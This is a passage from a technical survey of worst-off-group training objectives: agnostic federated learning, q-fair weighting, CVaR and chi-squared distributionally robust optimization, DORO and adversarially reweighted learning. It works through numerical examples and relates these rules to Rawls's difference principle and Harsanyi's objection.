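The skewness $\mathfrak{s}(\lambda)$ of a mixture with client weights $\lambda$ equals 1 when the weights match the clients' shares of the data. It rises to $m/m_k$, the total number of examples divided by client $k$'s, when client $k$ gets all the weight. "Agnostic Federated Learning" proves a bound on how far a mixture's true loss can exceed its training loss, and one term of the bound grows with $\sqrt{\mathfrak{s}(\lambda)/m}$. Dividing $m$ by the skewness gives a rough effective number of examples. One of the paper's datasets has 32,561 people, of whom 413 hold a doctorate. An even mixture of people with and without doctorates has a skewness of about 20, so this term is as large as it would be with about 1,630 examples and a skewness of 1.

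Their full training objective subtracts a penalty for skewness inside the maximization:

$$\min_f \max_{\lambda} \left[\sum_k \lambda_k \hat R_k(f) + \gamma \lVert f \rVert - \mu\left(\mathfrak{s}(\lambda) - 1\right)\right].$$

Here $\hat R_k$ is the training loss, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of a penalty on model complexity. With $\mu = 0$, the rule is max-min over the permitted mixtures. If those mixtures include the training proportions, then as $\mu$ grows, the worst-case mixture moves toward those proportions and the rule approaches average-loss training.

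The skewness penalty lowers the weights of small clients, so Mohri and colleagues give up some protection on mixtures with little data. Group DRO's adjustment for group size instead raises the weights of small groups, because Sagawa and colleagues wanted training to put extra effort into those groups.

The same bound explains why, when there are many clients, *Agnostic Federated Learning* recommends grouping them into clusters with plenty of examples and fairly uniform data. If every mixture of single clients is allowed, the largest skewness is $m/m_k$ for the smallest client, so one phone with a few examples makes the worst-case guarantee very weak. A clustering algorithm could find the clusters, or the designer could group people by native language or by the app they are typing in.

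### The algorithm

Mohri and colleagues describe training as a game in which a learner picks the model to lower the loss and nature picks the mixture to raise it. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate the gradients from random examples. For the weights, the gradient is simply the list of client losses. For the model, the algorithm either draws one example from every client and weights it by $\lambda_k$, or draws a single client with probability $\lambda_k$.
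2. Move the model's parameters a small step downhill.
3. Add a small multiple of each client's loss to its weight, then replace the weights with the nearest mixture in $\Lambda$.

Suppose the two-group example starts at $t = 2$ with equal weights, step sizes of 0.1 and exact losses of 1 and 4. In the first round the gradients cancel, so $t$ does not move. The weights rise to 0.6 and 0.9, and the algorithm then projects them to the nearest pair that sums to one, 0.35 and 0.65. In the second round $t$ rises to 2.06. The weights, still updated with the losses at $t = 2$, become 0.45 and 1.05 before projection and 0.2 and 0.8 after it. If $\Lambda$ required at least 0.25 for each group, the projection would give 0.25 and 0.75 instead. These weights can reach exactly zero, unlike Group DRO's exponentiated weights.

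The algorithm returns the average of the parameters over $T$ rounds. For convex losses, the expected amount by which its worst-case loss exceeds the lowest achievable is at most

$$\frac{3R_W\sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + G_w^2} + 3R_\Lambda\sqrt{\sigma_\lambda^2 + G_\lambda^2}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

The first term is for the model and the second is for the weights. In each, $R$ bounds the size of the vector, $G$ bounds its gradient, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimate. With $p$ clients and losses of at most $M$, $\sigma_\lambda^2$ can be as large as $p^2M^2$, so doubling the number of clients can require about four times as many rounds.

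### Three experiments

Mohri and colleagues compared the agnostic model with one trained on the pooled data, using three datasets. On Adult, a census dataset, a logistic regression predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. On Fashion MNIST, they kept the three kinds of clothing that were hardest for a simple classifier to label and treated each as a client. The third dataset combined movie dialogue with documents, and a small neural network predicted the next word.

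| Dataset | Group | Pooled | Agnostic | Trained on that group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy (%) | doctorate | 69.6 | 71.5 | 73.6 |
| | no doctorate | 82.2 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Fashion MNIST, accuracy (%) | shirt | 71.2 | 74.5 | – |
| | pullover | 87.8 | 87.6 | – |
| | T-shirt/top | 86.2 | 84.9 | – |
| Text, perplexity (lower is better) | documents | 97.0 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| | conversation | 62.5 | 78.5 | 61.0 |

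The worst-off group improved in all three cases, and on Fashion MNIST the overall accuracy also rose slightly. But on Adult, the changes in accuracy, applied to the training population, amount to about 8 more correct predictions for people with doctorates and about 650 fewer for everyone else. That trade makes sense only for someone who thinks the future population might consist largely of people with doctorates, or who gives the worst-off group strict priority.

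The text results look different when each group is compared with the model trained for it alone. Pooled training leaves documents 13.0 points of perplexity above that model and conversation 1.5 points above, while agnostic training leaves them 2.4 and 17.5 points above. The pooled model therefore has the smaller maximum regret, at least if the separately trained models fairly estimate each group's ideal. On Adult, the agnostic model still does better by this measure, with both groups about 2 points short of their own models.

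All three experiments allowed every mixture, so they say nothing about how well narrower sets work.

### The coin-flip client

To show that pooled training can fail even with unlimited data, Mohri and colleagues construct a case with two clients of equal size. Client 1's label is always 1. Client 2's label is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. The inputs are identical, so all a model can do is choose one probability $p$ for the label 1. With cross-entropy loss and natural logarithms, the clients' losses are

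$$R_1(p) = -\log p, \qquad R_2(p) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p).$$

Three quarters of the pooled labels are 1, so average-loss training chooses $p = 3/4$. Client 2 then has the higher loss, $\log(4/\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.837$. The agnostic solution is $p = 1/2$, where both clients have a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. No model can have a lower worst-case loss, because client 2's loss cannot fall below $\log 2$. Proposition 1 of "Agnostic Federated Learning" is that the worst-case loss from pooled training can exceed that from agnostic training by at least the difference, $\log(2/\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.144$.

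The proof is correct, but the example is also an argument against the agnostic rule. The value $p = 1/2$ is client 2's ideal, although client 1 could have had a loss of zero. Client 1's group weight at the solution is zero, so its perfectly predictable data have no influence on the model. Setting client 1's regret, $-\log p$, equal to client 2's, $-\frac{1}{2}\log(4p(1-p))$, gives $p^2 = 4p(1-p)$, so the regret rule would choose $p = 0.8$ instead.

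| Rule | $p$ | Losses (1, 2) | Regrets (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 0.75 | 0.288, 0.837 | 0.288, 0.144 |
| Agnostic (levels) | 0.5 | 0.693, 0.693 | 0.693, 0 |
| Minimax regret | 0.8 | 0.223, 0.916 | 0.223, 0.223 |

If the goal is to limit cross-entropy loss without knowing which client the model will serve, $p = 1/2$ is still defensible, since it caps the expected loss at 0.693. But if the model has to output a label, any $p$ above one half makes it right every time on client 1 and half the time on client 2. Lowering $p$ to $1/2$ doesn't change its accuracy on client 2, and it makes the label for client 1 a random guess.

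### A softer rule

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, considered the agnostic rule too rigid, since it looks only at the worst device. They took a formula from the allocation of wireless bandwidth and minimized

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1} R_k(f)^{q+1},$$

where $p_k$ is the client's ordinary weight and $q$ is a number the designer picks. Each client's gradient gets a weight proportional to $p_k R_k^q$. With $q = 0$ this is the usual average. With $q = 1$ a client whose loss is four times as high counts four times as much, and as $q$ grows the rule approaches max-min. In the two-group example, $q = 1$ gives $t \approx 2.33$ and $q = 5$ gives $t \approx 2.57$, on the way from 2 to 2.75.

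This q-fair rule depends on ratios between losses, so adding the same constant to every client's loss can change its solution, whereas the max-min solution stays the same. The useful value of $q$ also varies widely between datasets. Li and colleagues used 5 on vehicle sensor data and 0.001 on Shakespeare text. On the vehicle data, the rule raised accuracy for the worst tenth of devices from 43.0% to 69.9%, while average accuracy stayed near 87%. The worst tenth gained less on the other three datasets, between 2 and 12 points, and average accuracy on synthetic data fell by 1.8 points.

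On Adult, the q-fair rule reached 74.4% test accuracy on people with doctorates, against 73.0% for the agnostic rule. On Fashion MNIST, it reached 74.7% on shirts, against 71.4%. These results are odd because the agnostic rule is the stricter of the two and was designed to do best on the worst-off group. But the q-fair rule's lead may not mean much, since both objectives concern training loss rather than test accuracy, and the agnostic results varied by 2 to 4 points between runs.

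### Many small clients

Running the original algorithm on millions of phones would take several hundred thousand rounds of communication, according to Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021). Their *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* describes AgnosticFedAvg, a version that treats pooled domains, such as regions or types of text, as the groups. The server sends each selected phone the model and a scaling factor for every domain, equal to the domain's current weight divided by its recent number of examples. The phone measures the model's loss on each domain it has data for, trains for several steps with its examples scaled by these factors, and sends back the results. Cryptography lets the server see only totals over all phones, which it uses to average the models and raise the weights of domains with high losses.

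If each client's data are a mixture of the domains, no client can have a higher expected loss than the worst domain. Reducing the highest loss among a few domains therefore lowers the upper bound on the expected loss of every client, such as a phone.

Ro and colleagues tested this on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow and in a live trial with Spanish phone keyboards. The table gives perplexity. The third column shows a model trained only on the domain that was hardest under FedAvg, which was answers for Stack Overflow and Argentina for the keyboards.

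| Domain | FedAvg | Hardest domain only | AgnosticFedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow answers | 53.1 | 52.9 | 51.9 |
| Stack Overflow questions | 43.4 | 64.2 | 52.7 |
| Spanish, Argentina | 56.0 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| Spanish, Latin America | 50.5 | 62.2 | 60.6 |
| Spanish, United States | 44.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

In both cases AgnosticFedAvg gave the hardest domain its best result, better even than a model trained on that domain alone. Data from other domains evidently helped, so a model trained on one group alone can fall short of the best result possible for that group. But the losses elsewhere were large. Answers gained 1.2 points, while questions lost 9.3. In the keyboard trial, the max-min rule worsened the worst case it was meant to improve, as the highest perplexity in any region rose from 56.0 to 60.6. A fully converged solution should not do that on its training data, so perhaps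 the weights had not settled or the trial data differed from the training data.

Another problem is that clients drift toward their own solutions when they train for several steps between messages, as Sun and Wei (2022) showed in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*. With a constant step size, training can then settle at a point that does not solve the minimax problem. To correct this, they subtract the client's own gradient at the start of the round from each local step and add the average gradient of all clients. They prove fast convergence for objectives that curve strictly in both the model and the maximizing variable, which excludes the plain agnostic objective because it is linear in the client weights.

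### Uncertainty within each client

The agnostic rule guards against an unknown mix of clients but takes each client's own data at face value. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, add a second layer of caution. Their method, BiDRO-FedAvg, replaces the loss on each example $\zeta$ by

$$\max_{\xi} \left[\ell(f, \xi) - \rho_k\, c(\zeta, \xi)\right].$$

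An imagined adversary may change the example $\zeta$ to $\xi$, but incurs a penalty of $\rho_k$ times the distance moved, $c(\zeta, \xi)$. A small $\rho_k$ suits a client with little data, whose sample may be unrepresentative. The method then takes the worst mixture of clients as before.

Liu and colleagues tested BiDRO-FedAvg on simulated demand in six markets. The first market supplied 60% of the training data and the last only 2.5%, and these shares were reversed at deployment. When every client took part in every round, the mean squared error was 0.0352 for FedAvg, 0.0148 for the agnostic algorithm and 0.0136 for BiDRO-FedAvg. Most of the improvement therefore came from guarding against a change in the mix, which the agnostic algorithm already does. When the mix did not change, FedAvg had the lowest error. The second layer's contribution is less certain, because the researchers chose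 the six prices themselves and set them lowest for the markets with the least training data, which made up most of the mix at deployment.

### Groups, units and the influence of a noisy client

The designer decides who counts as a group. If the groups are clusters, the max-min rule protects each cluster rather than each person. Someone whose data resemble no mixture of the clusters has no guarantee.

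The objective has no disagreement point, which is a stranger omission here than in group DRO because a hospital or company in a federation often has an obvious one, the model it could train alone. In the text experiment, an organization that held only the conversation data would do better by staying out, with a perplexity of 61.0 instead of 78.5. Mohri and colleagues suggest that clients could blend the shared model with a local one, which would reduce this problem.

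The objective compares clients by raw cross-entropy, without subtracting anything for noise, which is why the coin-flip client controlled the model. A dishonest client could gain the same control by randomizing its labels, and a server that receives only losses could not tell the two clients apart. In AgnosticFedAvg, phones compute their own losses, so a client could also falsely report a high loss. The cryptography that protects privacy would then hide which client sent the false report.

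Narrowing $\Lambda$ limits the damage that a noisy client can do to the others. If the coin-flip client's weight could not exceed 0.75, the solution would move from $p = 0.5$ to 0.625 and client 1's loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.470. The skewness penalty limits the weights of small clients most, so it offers less protection against a client that has, or claims to have, many examples.

In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) found that fairness methods that give more weight to badly served devices can make training highly vulnerable to malicious devices. They studied three attacks: corrupting the labels, sending random parameters, and scaling up a harmful update until it dominates the average. The defences they compared included taking the median of the clients' updates, clipping large updates and discarding suspicious ones. Such filters can also exclude honest clients with rare data, who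 are often the ones a max-min rule is meant to help.

Their own defence, also called Ditto, gives each client a personal model $v_k$ that minimizes

$$R_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w \rVert^2,$$

where $w$ is the shared model and $\lambda$ is now a single number that sets how closely the two must agree. A corrupted shared model does less harm when clients can move away from it. Averaged over datasets and attacks, Ditto raised accuracy on honest devices by about 6 points over the strongest of the other defences. In most of these experiments ordinary FedAvg trained the shared model, so the result does not show that a max-min model becomes safe once clients personalize it.

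Other defences also change the weights. *Aggregation Weighting of Federated Learning via Generalization Bound Estimation* (2023) reports better accuracy with 40% noise added to two image datasets, but again for FedAvg-type methods. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) nearly reverses the agnostic rule. It chooses client weights to minimize its objective instead of maximizing it, and caps each weight at $1/(n-b)$, so that exactly $b$ of the $n$ clients drop out. The designer has to guess $b$ in advance, and an honest client with unusual data could be among those dropped.

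## Finding the worst-off when groups are not labelled

Group DRO and agnostic federated learning require a group label for each training example, and many organizations do not have these labels. American lenders, for example, must lend fairly but generally may not record an applicant's race or sex (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020, *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*). *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposes a max-min rule that protects every group making up at least a certain share of the users, without identifying its members.

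### How a badly served group shrinks

Hashimoto and colleagues were worried about more than one round of training. If a speech recognizer makes many errors on a minority accent, some speakers with that accent stop using it. Their speech then disappears from the data, and the next model serves the remaining speakers even worse. If $N_g^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $g$ in round $t$, the model of this process is

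$$N_g^{(t+1)} = N_g^{(t)}\,\nu(R_g) + b_g.$$

Here $\nu(R_g)$ is the fraction of users who stay when their group's loss is $R_g$, and $b_g$ is the number of new users.

In one of their examples, the model outputs a single number $\theta$. One group wants $-1$, the other wants $1$, and the loss is squared error. Each round, a group with average loss $R_g$ keeps a fraction $e^{-R_g}$ of its users. If the groups are equal in size, minimizing average loss gives $\theta = 0$, and both groups have a loss of 1. But this balance is unstable. Suppose 1,700 users want $-1$, 1,500 want $1$, and each group gains 1,000 new users per round (these numbers are invented). Training moves $\theta$ to $-0.0625$, so the larger group keeps 41.5% of its users and the smaller keeps 32.3%. The next round starts with 1,706 and 1,485 users. The gap has grown from 200 to 221, and it keeps growing until the model serves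 only one group.

### Protecting every group above a minimum share

Suppose the designer knows only that every group worth protecting makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the users. No example can then be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common within such a group as in the whole population. The designer can therefore train the model to minimize its highest average loss over all reweightings of the data that multiply no example's weight by more than $1/\alpha$. Each protected group corresponds to one of these reweightings, so its average loss cannot exceed that maximum.

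The worst reweighting spreads all the weight evenly over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. The average loss of those examples is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) defines it through the same limit on the weights:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \max_Q \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] : \frac{dQ}{dP} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\right\},$$

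where $P$ is the original distribution and $Q$ the reweighted one.

In an invented dataset of ten examples, six ordinary majority examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. A seventh majority example has the wrong label and a loss of 4.6. Three minority examples have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The minority's average loss is 1.2 and the majority's is 0.83, so the minority would be the worse-off group under group DRO.

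| Protected fraction $\alpha$ | CVaR | Weight on the minority | Weight on the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.94 | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.70 | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 2.40 | 67% | 33% |
| 20% | 3.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 4.60 | 0% | 100% |

At $\alpha = 30\%$, the minority's actual share, the guarantee holds but is loose: CVaR is 2.4, twice the minority's loss.

Hashimoto and colleagues used a different set of reweightings, a chi-squared ball. It limits the average squared distance of the multipliers from 1:

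$$\max_Q \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] : \mathbb{E}_P\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP} - 1\right)^2\right] \le r\right\}, \qquad r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)^2.$$

A group with share $\alpha$ has multipliers between 0 and $1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is at most one half, every multiplier is within $1/\alpha - 1$ of 1, so the group lies inside the ball and its loss cannot exceed the maximum over the ball. The radius is larger than necessary, because the average squared distance from 1 for such a group is at most $1/\alpha - 1$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the radius is 16, but 4 would be enough.

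The maximum has an equivalent form that is easier to train with:

$$\min_\eta \left\{\sqrt{1 + r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\left[(\ell - \eta)_+^2\right]} + \eta\right\}.$$

The subscript means that negative values count as zero. (Hashimoto and colleagues write $2r$ under the first root, which fits a divergence defined with a factor of one half.) Examples with losses below the threshold $\eta$ have no influence, and the others are weighted in proportion to how far their losses exceed $\eta$. In practice the designer fixes $\eta$, minimizes the average squared excess, and then searches over $\eta$.

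With the ten examples and $\alpha = 30\%$, the chi-squared bound is 3.9 and the example with the wrong label gets 79% of the weight. The smaller radius would lower the bound to 2.9. The bound is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. It is loosest when a group with a low average loss has a small tail of very high losses, and the rule may then prioritize that group even though another has a higher average loss.

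Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that no group's share falls below $\alpha$ if this worst-case loss stays low enough in every round. The threshold depends on how users react. For example, suppose no group ever keeps more than 90% of its users and the minority supplies 30% of the new ones. To hold the minority's share above 20%, their condition requires the model to keep at least 85% of minority users each round. They concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

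### The simulation and the user study

The simulation had two groups, each with 1,000 new users per round, and a classifier that retrained every round. Users left in proportion to its error rate. One boundary served both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. Under average-loss training, random fluctuations eventually upset the balance between the groups, and on most runs the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the chi-squared rule, set for a smallest group of 20%, the minority's accuracy stayed at about 80%. Even a minority of 1% had an accuracy of 75%.

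For the user study, Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained one system with each method on each of five mixes of the two dialects. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using one system, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would use the system again. There were 1,000 responses in all.

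The researchers then simulated how the user base would change if users stayed or left at the reported rates. The chi-squared rule raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention among users of Standard American English fell slightly. This is decent evidence that the rule can help a minority dialect, but nobody observed users leaving over time, and the workers may not have spoken the dialect they typed.

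The minority also ended up more satisfied than the majority, apparently because people valued correct guesses of slang more than correct guesses of common words. The training loss did not capture that difference, so the group with the highest loss was not necessarily the least satisfied.

### Who counts as worst off

The designer sets how small a group the rule protects by choosing $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the rule is average-loss training. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the rule approaches training on only the highest-loss example, which in the table was mislabelled. The loss alone cannot distinguish a labelling error from a person whom the model serves badly.

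A score based on the single worst case can also be useless for comparing models. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) reports that 83% of the search systems submitted to a 2021 benchmark tied when scored by their worst query.

Like group DRO, the method has no disagreement point and compares raw losses, but it compares the losses of single examples instead of group averages. Under CVaR, the cap of $1/\alpha$ limits any one example's influence, but at $\alpha = 0.05$ a noisy 5% of the data could still receive all the weight.

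### Discarding the highest losses

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested whether outliers caused the poor results. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. CVaR and the chi-squared rule both did worse than average-loss training, even for the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated. After the researchers removed the 1,000 examples with the highest losses, both became accurate and stable. The removed examples were a fifth of the data and must have included some hard but correct cases, so this does not prove that they were errors. But when the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, average-loss training did only slightly worse, while the other two did much worse and became unstable again.

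Their remedy, DORO, discards the small fraction $\varepsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and applies CVaR or the chi-squared rule to the rest. In the ten-example case, discarding one example leaves nine, and the minority makes up the worst third. CVaR at one third then equals the minority's average loss, 1.2. But if the highest-loss example had been labelled correctly, DORO would have discarded the person the model served worst.

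Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. Worst-group test accuracies were:

| Dataset | Average-loss training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO helps in every row, though several of the differences are within the margin of error. Average accuracy on CelebA was 95.0% with average-loss training and 82% to 84% with CVaR and both chi-squared versions, so accuracy for everyone else was much lower.

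These results also depended on group labels. Training used none, but Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and the final model by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They tried several ways to choose without these labels and found none satisfactory. The best $\alpha$ on CelebA was about 0.25, far larger than the smallest group's 0.8% share of the data, so the theoretical guarantee did not cover that group.

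DORO has a guarantee of its own, but it can be weak. If $\sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square loss, the loss of any group with share $\alpha$ or more is at most the larger of three times the DORO loss and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is about $3.0\sigma$. Any model with root-mean-square loss $\sigma$ already satisfies a limit of $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, about $3.2\sigma$, so the theorem adds little here. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also criticizes the algorithm because it has no proof of convergence and its filter can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

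### Requiring the worst-off to be recognizable

Lahoti and colleagues took a different approach, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL). They assumed that a real group has something in common that shows up in the data, whereas random labelling errors do not. Race may correlate with postal code, for example. In ARL, a second model, the adversary, sees each example's features $x_i$ and label $y_i$ and outputs a score $f_\phi(x_i, y_i)$ between 0 and 1. With $n$ examples, the weights are

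$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j, y_j)}.$$

The adversary adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to raise the weighted loss, and the main model adjusts its own to lower it. A simple adversary cannot single out a single mislabelled example, because it has to give similar scores to similar examples. A more complex adversary can find smaller groups but may also fit outliers. A linear adversary worked best in these experiments.

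The weights sum to $2n$, and the constant 1 contributes half of that, so half the weight is always spread evenly over all the data. This keeps a noisy group from dominating training completely, but it also means ARL is partly average-loss training.

Lahoti and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They chose all of ARL's settings without using group labels. The table gives the worst group's AUC on Adult, the law-school admissions dataset LSAC, and COMPAS. The third column shows the chi-squared rule with its threshold chosen for the best overall AUC.

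| Dataset | Average-loss training | Chi-squared | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The gains over average-loss training are small, and on COMPAS the result is worse. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to noisy labels and to groups that are hard to recognize. A linear model could predict race from the other data with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. These figures fit their explanation, although accuracy can also be high just because most people in a dataset belong to one group.

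They also flipped labels in Adult at random, with the chi-squared rule set to protect groups of at least 20%. ARL and the chi-squared rule did about equally well until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, after which the chi-squared rule's performance fell sharply. ARL also got worse with noise, so requiring groups to be recognizable only reduces the problem.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests give little reason to rely on plain CVaR. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that CVaR reached an average accuracy of 83.5% on CivilComments but only 23.0% in the worst of 16 groups. Zhai and colleagues reported a much higher worst-group accuracy of 63.9%, but they defined the groups differently and used labels to choose the model. In the 2026 comparison, a method that used group labels and allowed for contaminated data beat average-loss training by 49.4 points in the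 worst group.

A small amount of data with group labels may be enough. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a carefully checked set of this kind to decide how much weight to give the rest of the data, which has no group labels. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the class labels in the rest of the data.

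*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) addresses noise when the designer knows which environment each example came from. Weighting environments by their total loss favors noisy ones, so the method applies CVaR to each environment's squared average error, which leaves out random noise.

### What Rawls meant by the worst-off

Hashimoto and colleagues present their method as applying Rawls's difference principle, with accuracy as the resource to distribute. They also borrow his stability argument, that people in the worst-off group will support an arrangement that makes them as well off as possible. This fits their model, in which users stay or leave.

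For Rawls, the worst-off are the people in the social position with the lowest expectations of primary goods, which are all-purpose means such as income and wealth. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It* (2024) notes that he illustrates his principle with the average expectations of social classes and a worst-off "representative man". A person can therefore be badly off in some respect without belonging to the worst-off group.

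Defining the worst-off by highest loss instead of social position changes who belongs to the group. For a speech recognizer, the worst-off can include a rich person with an unusual accent and exclude a poor person whose speech it transcribes perfectly. With CVaR, the worst-off need not share a social position, and they can change after every training step.

Rawls also applied his principle to the basic structure of society, such as its constitution and economy, and not to single products, as the Prindle Institute (2026) stresses. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to an earlier paper on this problem, argues that applying the principle locally does not ensure fairness across society. A training objective also contains neither basic liberties nor fair equality of opportunity, which take precedence over the difference principle,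 as *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) points out.

Unlike the level rule, Rawls's difference principle has a starting point of a kind. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls as saying that the principle refers implicitly to equal division as a benchmark.

The machine-learning rules do resemble Rawls's principle in how they combine benefits within the worst-off group. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) observes that a worst-group rule is Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them, because it averages over each group's members. According to *Who are the least advantaged* (2006), Rawls's least advantaged group includes more than the strictly worst-off individuals, and his principle gives priority to the group's total or average benefit. A rule that protects a sizable group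 is therefore closer to his principle than one that protects only the single worst case.

### Harsanyi's objection and the replies

Rawls argued for his principles by imagining people who choose them behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be or how likely each position is. He thought they would follow the max-min rule, which philosophers call maximin. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He argued that people behind the veil should maximize expected utility, assuming an equal chance of being anyone.

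This objection applies directly to training, because someone with an equal chance of being any user, who treats loss as lost utility, would want the lowest average loss, which ERM provides. They would reject the agnostic model on Adult, which helped a few people with doctorates but did much more harm to everyone else. Rawls's reason for ignoring probabilities is also weaker here, because a designer can often estimate how common each group is. His reason is stronger when the future mix of users is unknown, as Mohri and colleagues assume.

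However, Harsanyi's view does not always favor ERM. If large errors hurt people more than proportionally, the expected-utility rule minimizes the average of a function that rises faster than the loss, much as the q-fair rule does. And if a minority leaves because the model serves them badly, the average over the remaining users omits them, though someone who cares about total utility has reason to count them.

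Philosophers still disagree about the original dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Rawls's conclusion fails on its own terms. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that Gustafsson's models beg the question in favor of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks that Rawls's setup expresses autonomy and reciprocity while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for everyone's utility, so the disagreement is not really about decision theory.

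*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the result a standoff. The argument for maximin is not compelling, but the sum of utilities is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximize. CVaR offers a range of such functions, from the average at $\alpha = 1$ to the single worst case as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Neither Rawls nor Harsanyi gives a designer a reason to choose any particular value in between.

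## Subtracting a reference loss: explained variance, minimax regret and DoReMi

Under the level rule, a group with noisy data can stay worst-off whatever the model does, as the coin-flip client did in agnostic federated learning. Training then keeps giving it weight although no model could serve it much better. Three methods are designed to prevent this by comparing each group's loss with a reference. Maximin explained variance uses the loss of a trivial prediction, and minimax regret uses the group's lowest achievable loss. DoReMi, a method for choosing the training data of language models, uses the loss of a small model trained beforehand.

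### Irreducible and reducible loss

With squared error, the best possible prediction for a case in group $g$ with inputs $X$ is the group's average outcome for such cases, $\mu_g(X)$. The error $Y - f(X)$ is the sum of $Y - \mu_g(X)$ and $\mu_g(X) - f(X)$. When one squares this sum and averages, the cross term disappears, because $Y - \mu_g(X)$ averages to zero for any given inputs. What remains is

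$$R_g(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\left[(Y - \mu_g(X))^2\right]}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\left[(\mu_g(X) - f(X))^2\right]}_{\text{reducible}}.$$

The irreducible part does not depend on the model $f$. Cross-entropy splits in the same way, into the randomness of the labels and the distance between the true probabilities and the model's. The model class may not contain $\mu_g$, so a group's lowest achievable loss, $R_g(f_g^*)$, can be higher than its irreducible loss. Regret is the group's loss minus $R_g(f_g^*)$.

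Suppose group $h$ is so noisy that it has the highest loss even under its own ideal model, $f_h^*$. Then for any model $f$,

$$\max_g R_g(f) \ge R_h(f) \ge R_h(f_h^*) = \max_g R_g(f_h^*).$$

So $f_h^*$ solves the level rule, and small changes in the other groups' data do not change this solution. The weights in group DRO make this worse. At $f_h^*$ the average gradient of group $h$ is zero, so more training on its data does not improve the model, but its loss is still the highest. Each pair of draws, one from group $h$ and one from another group $g$, multiplies the ratio of $h$'s weight to $g$'s by $\exp(\eta_q(R_h - R_g))$. With a loss gap of 1 and a step size of 0.01, the ratio doubles about every 70 pairs.

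### Explained variance over a zero prediction

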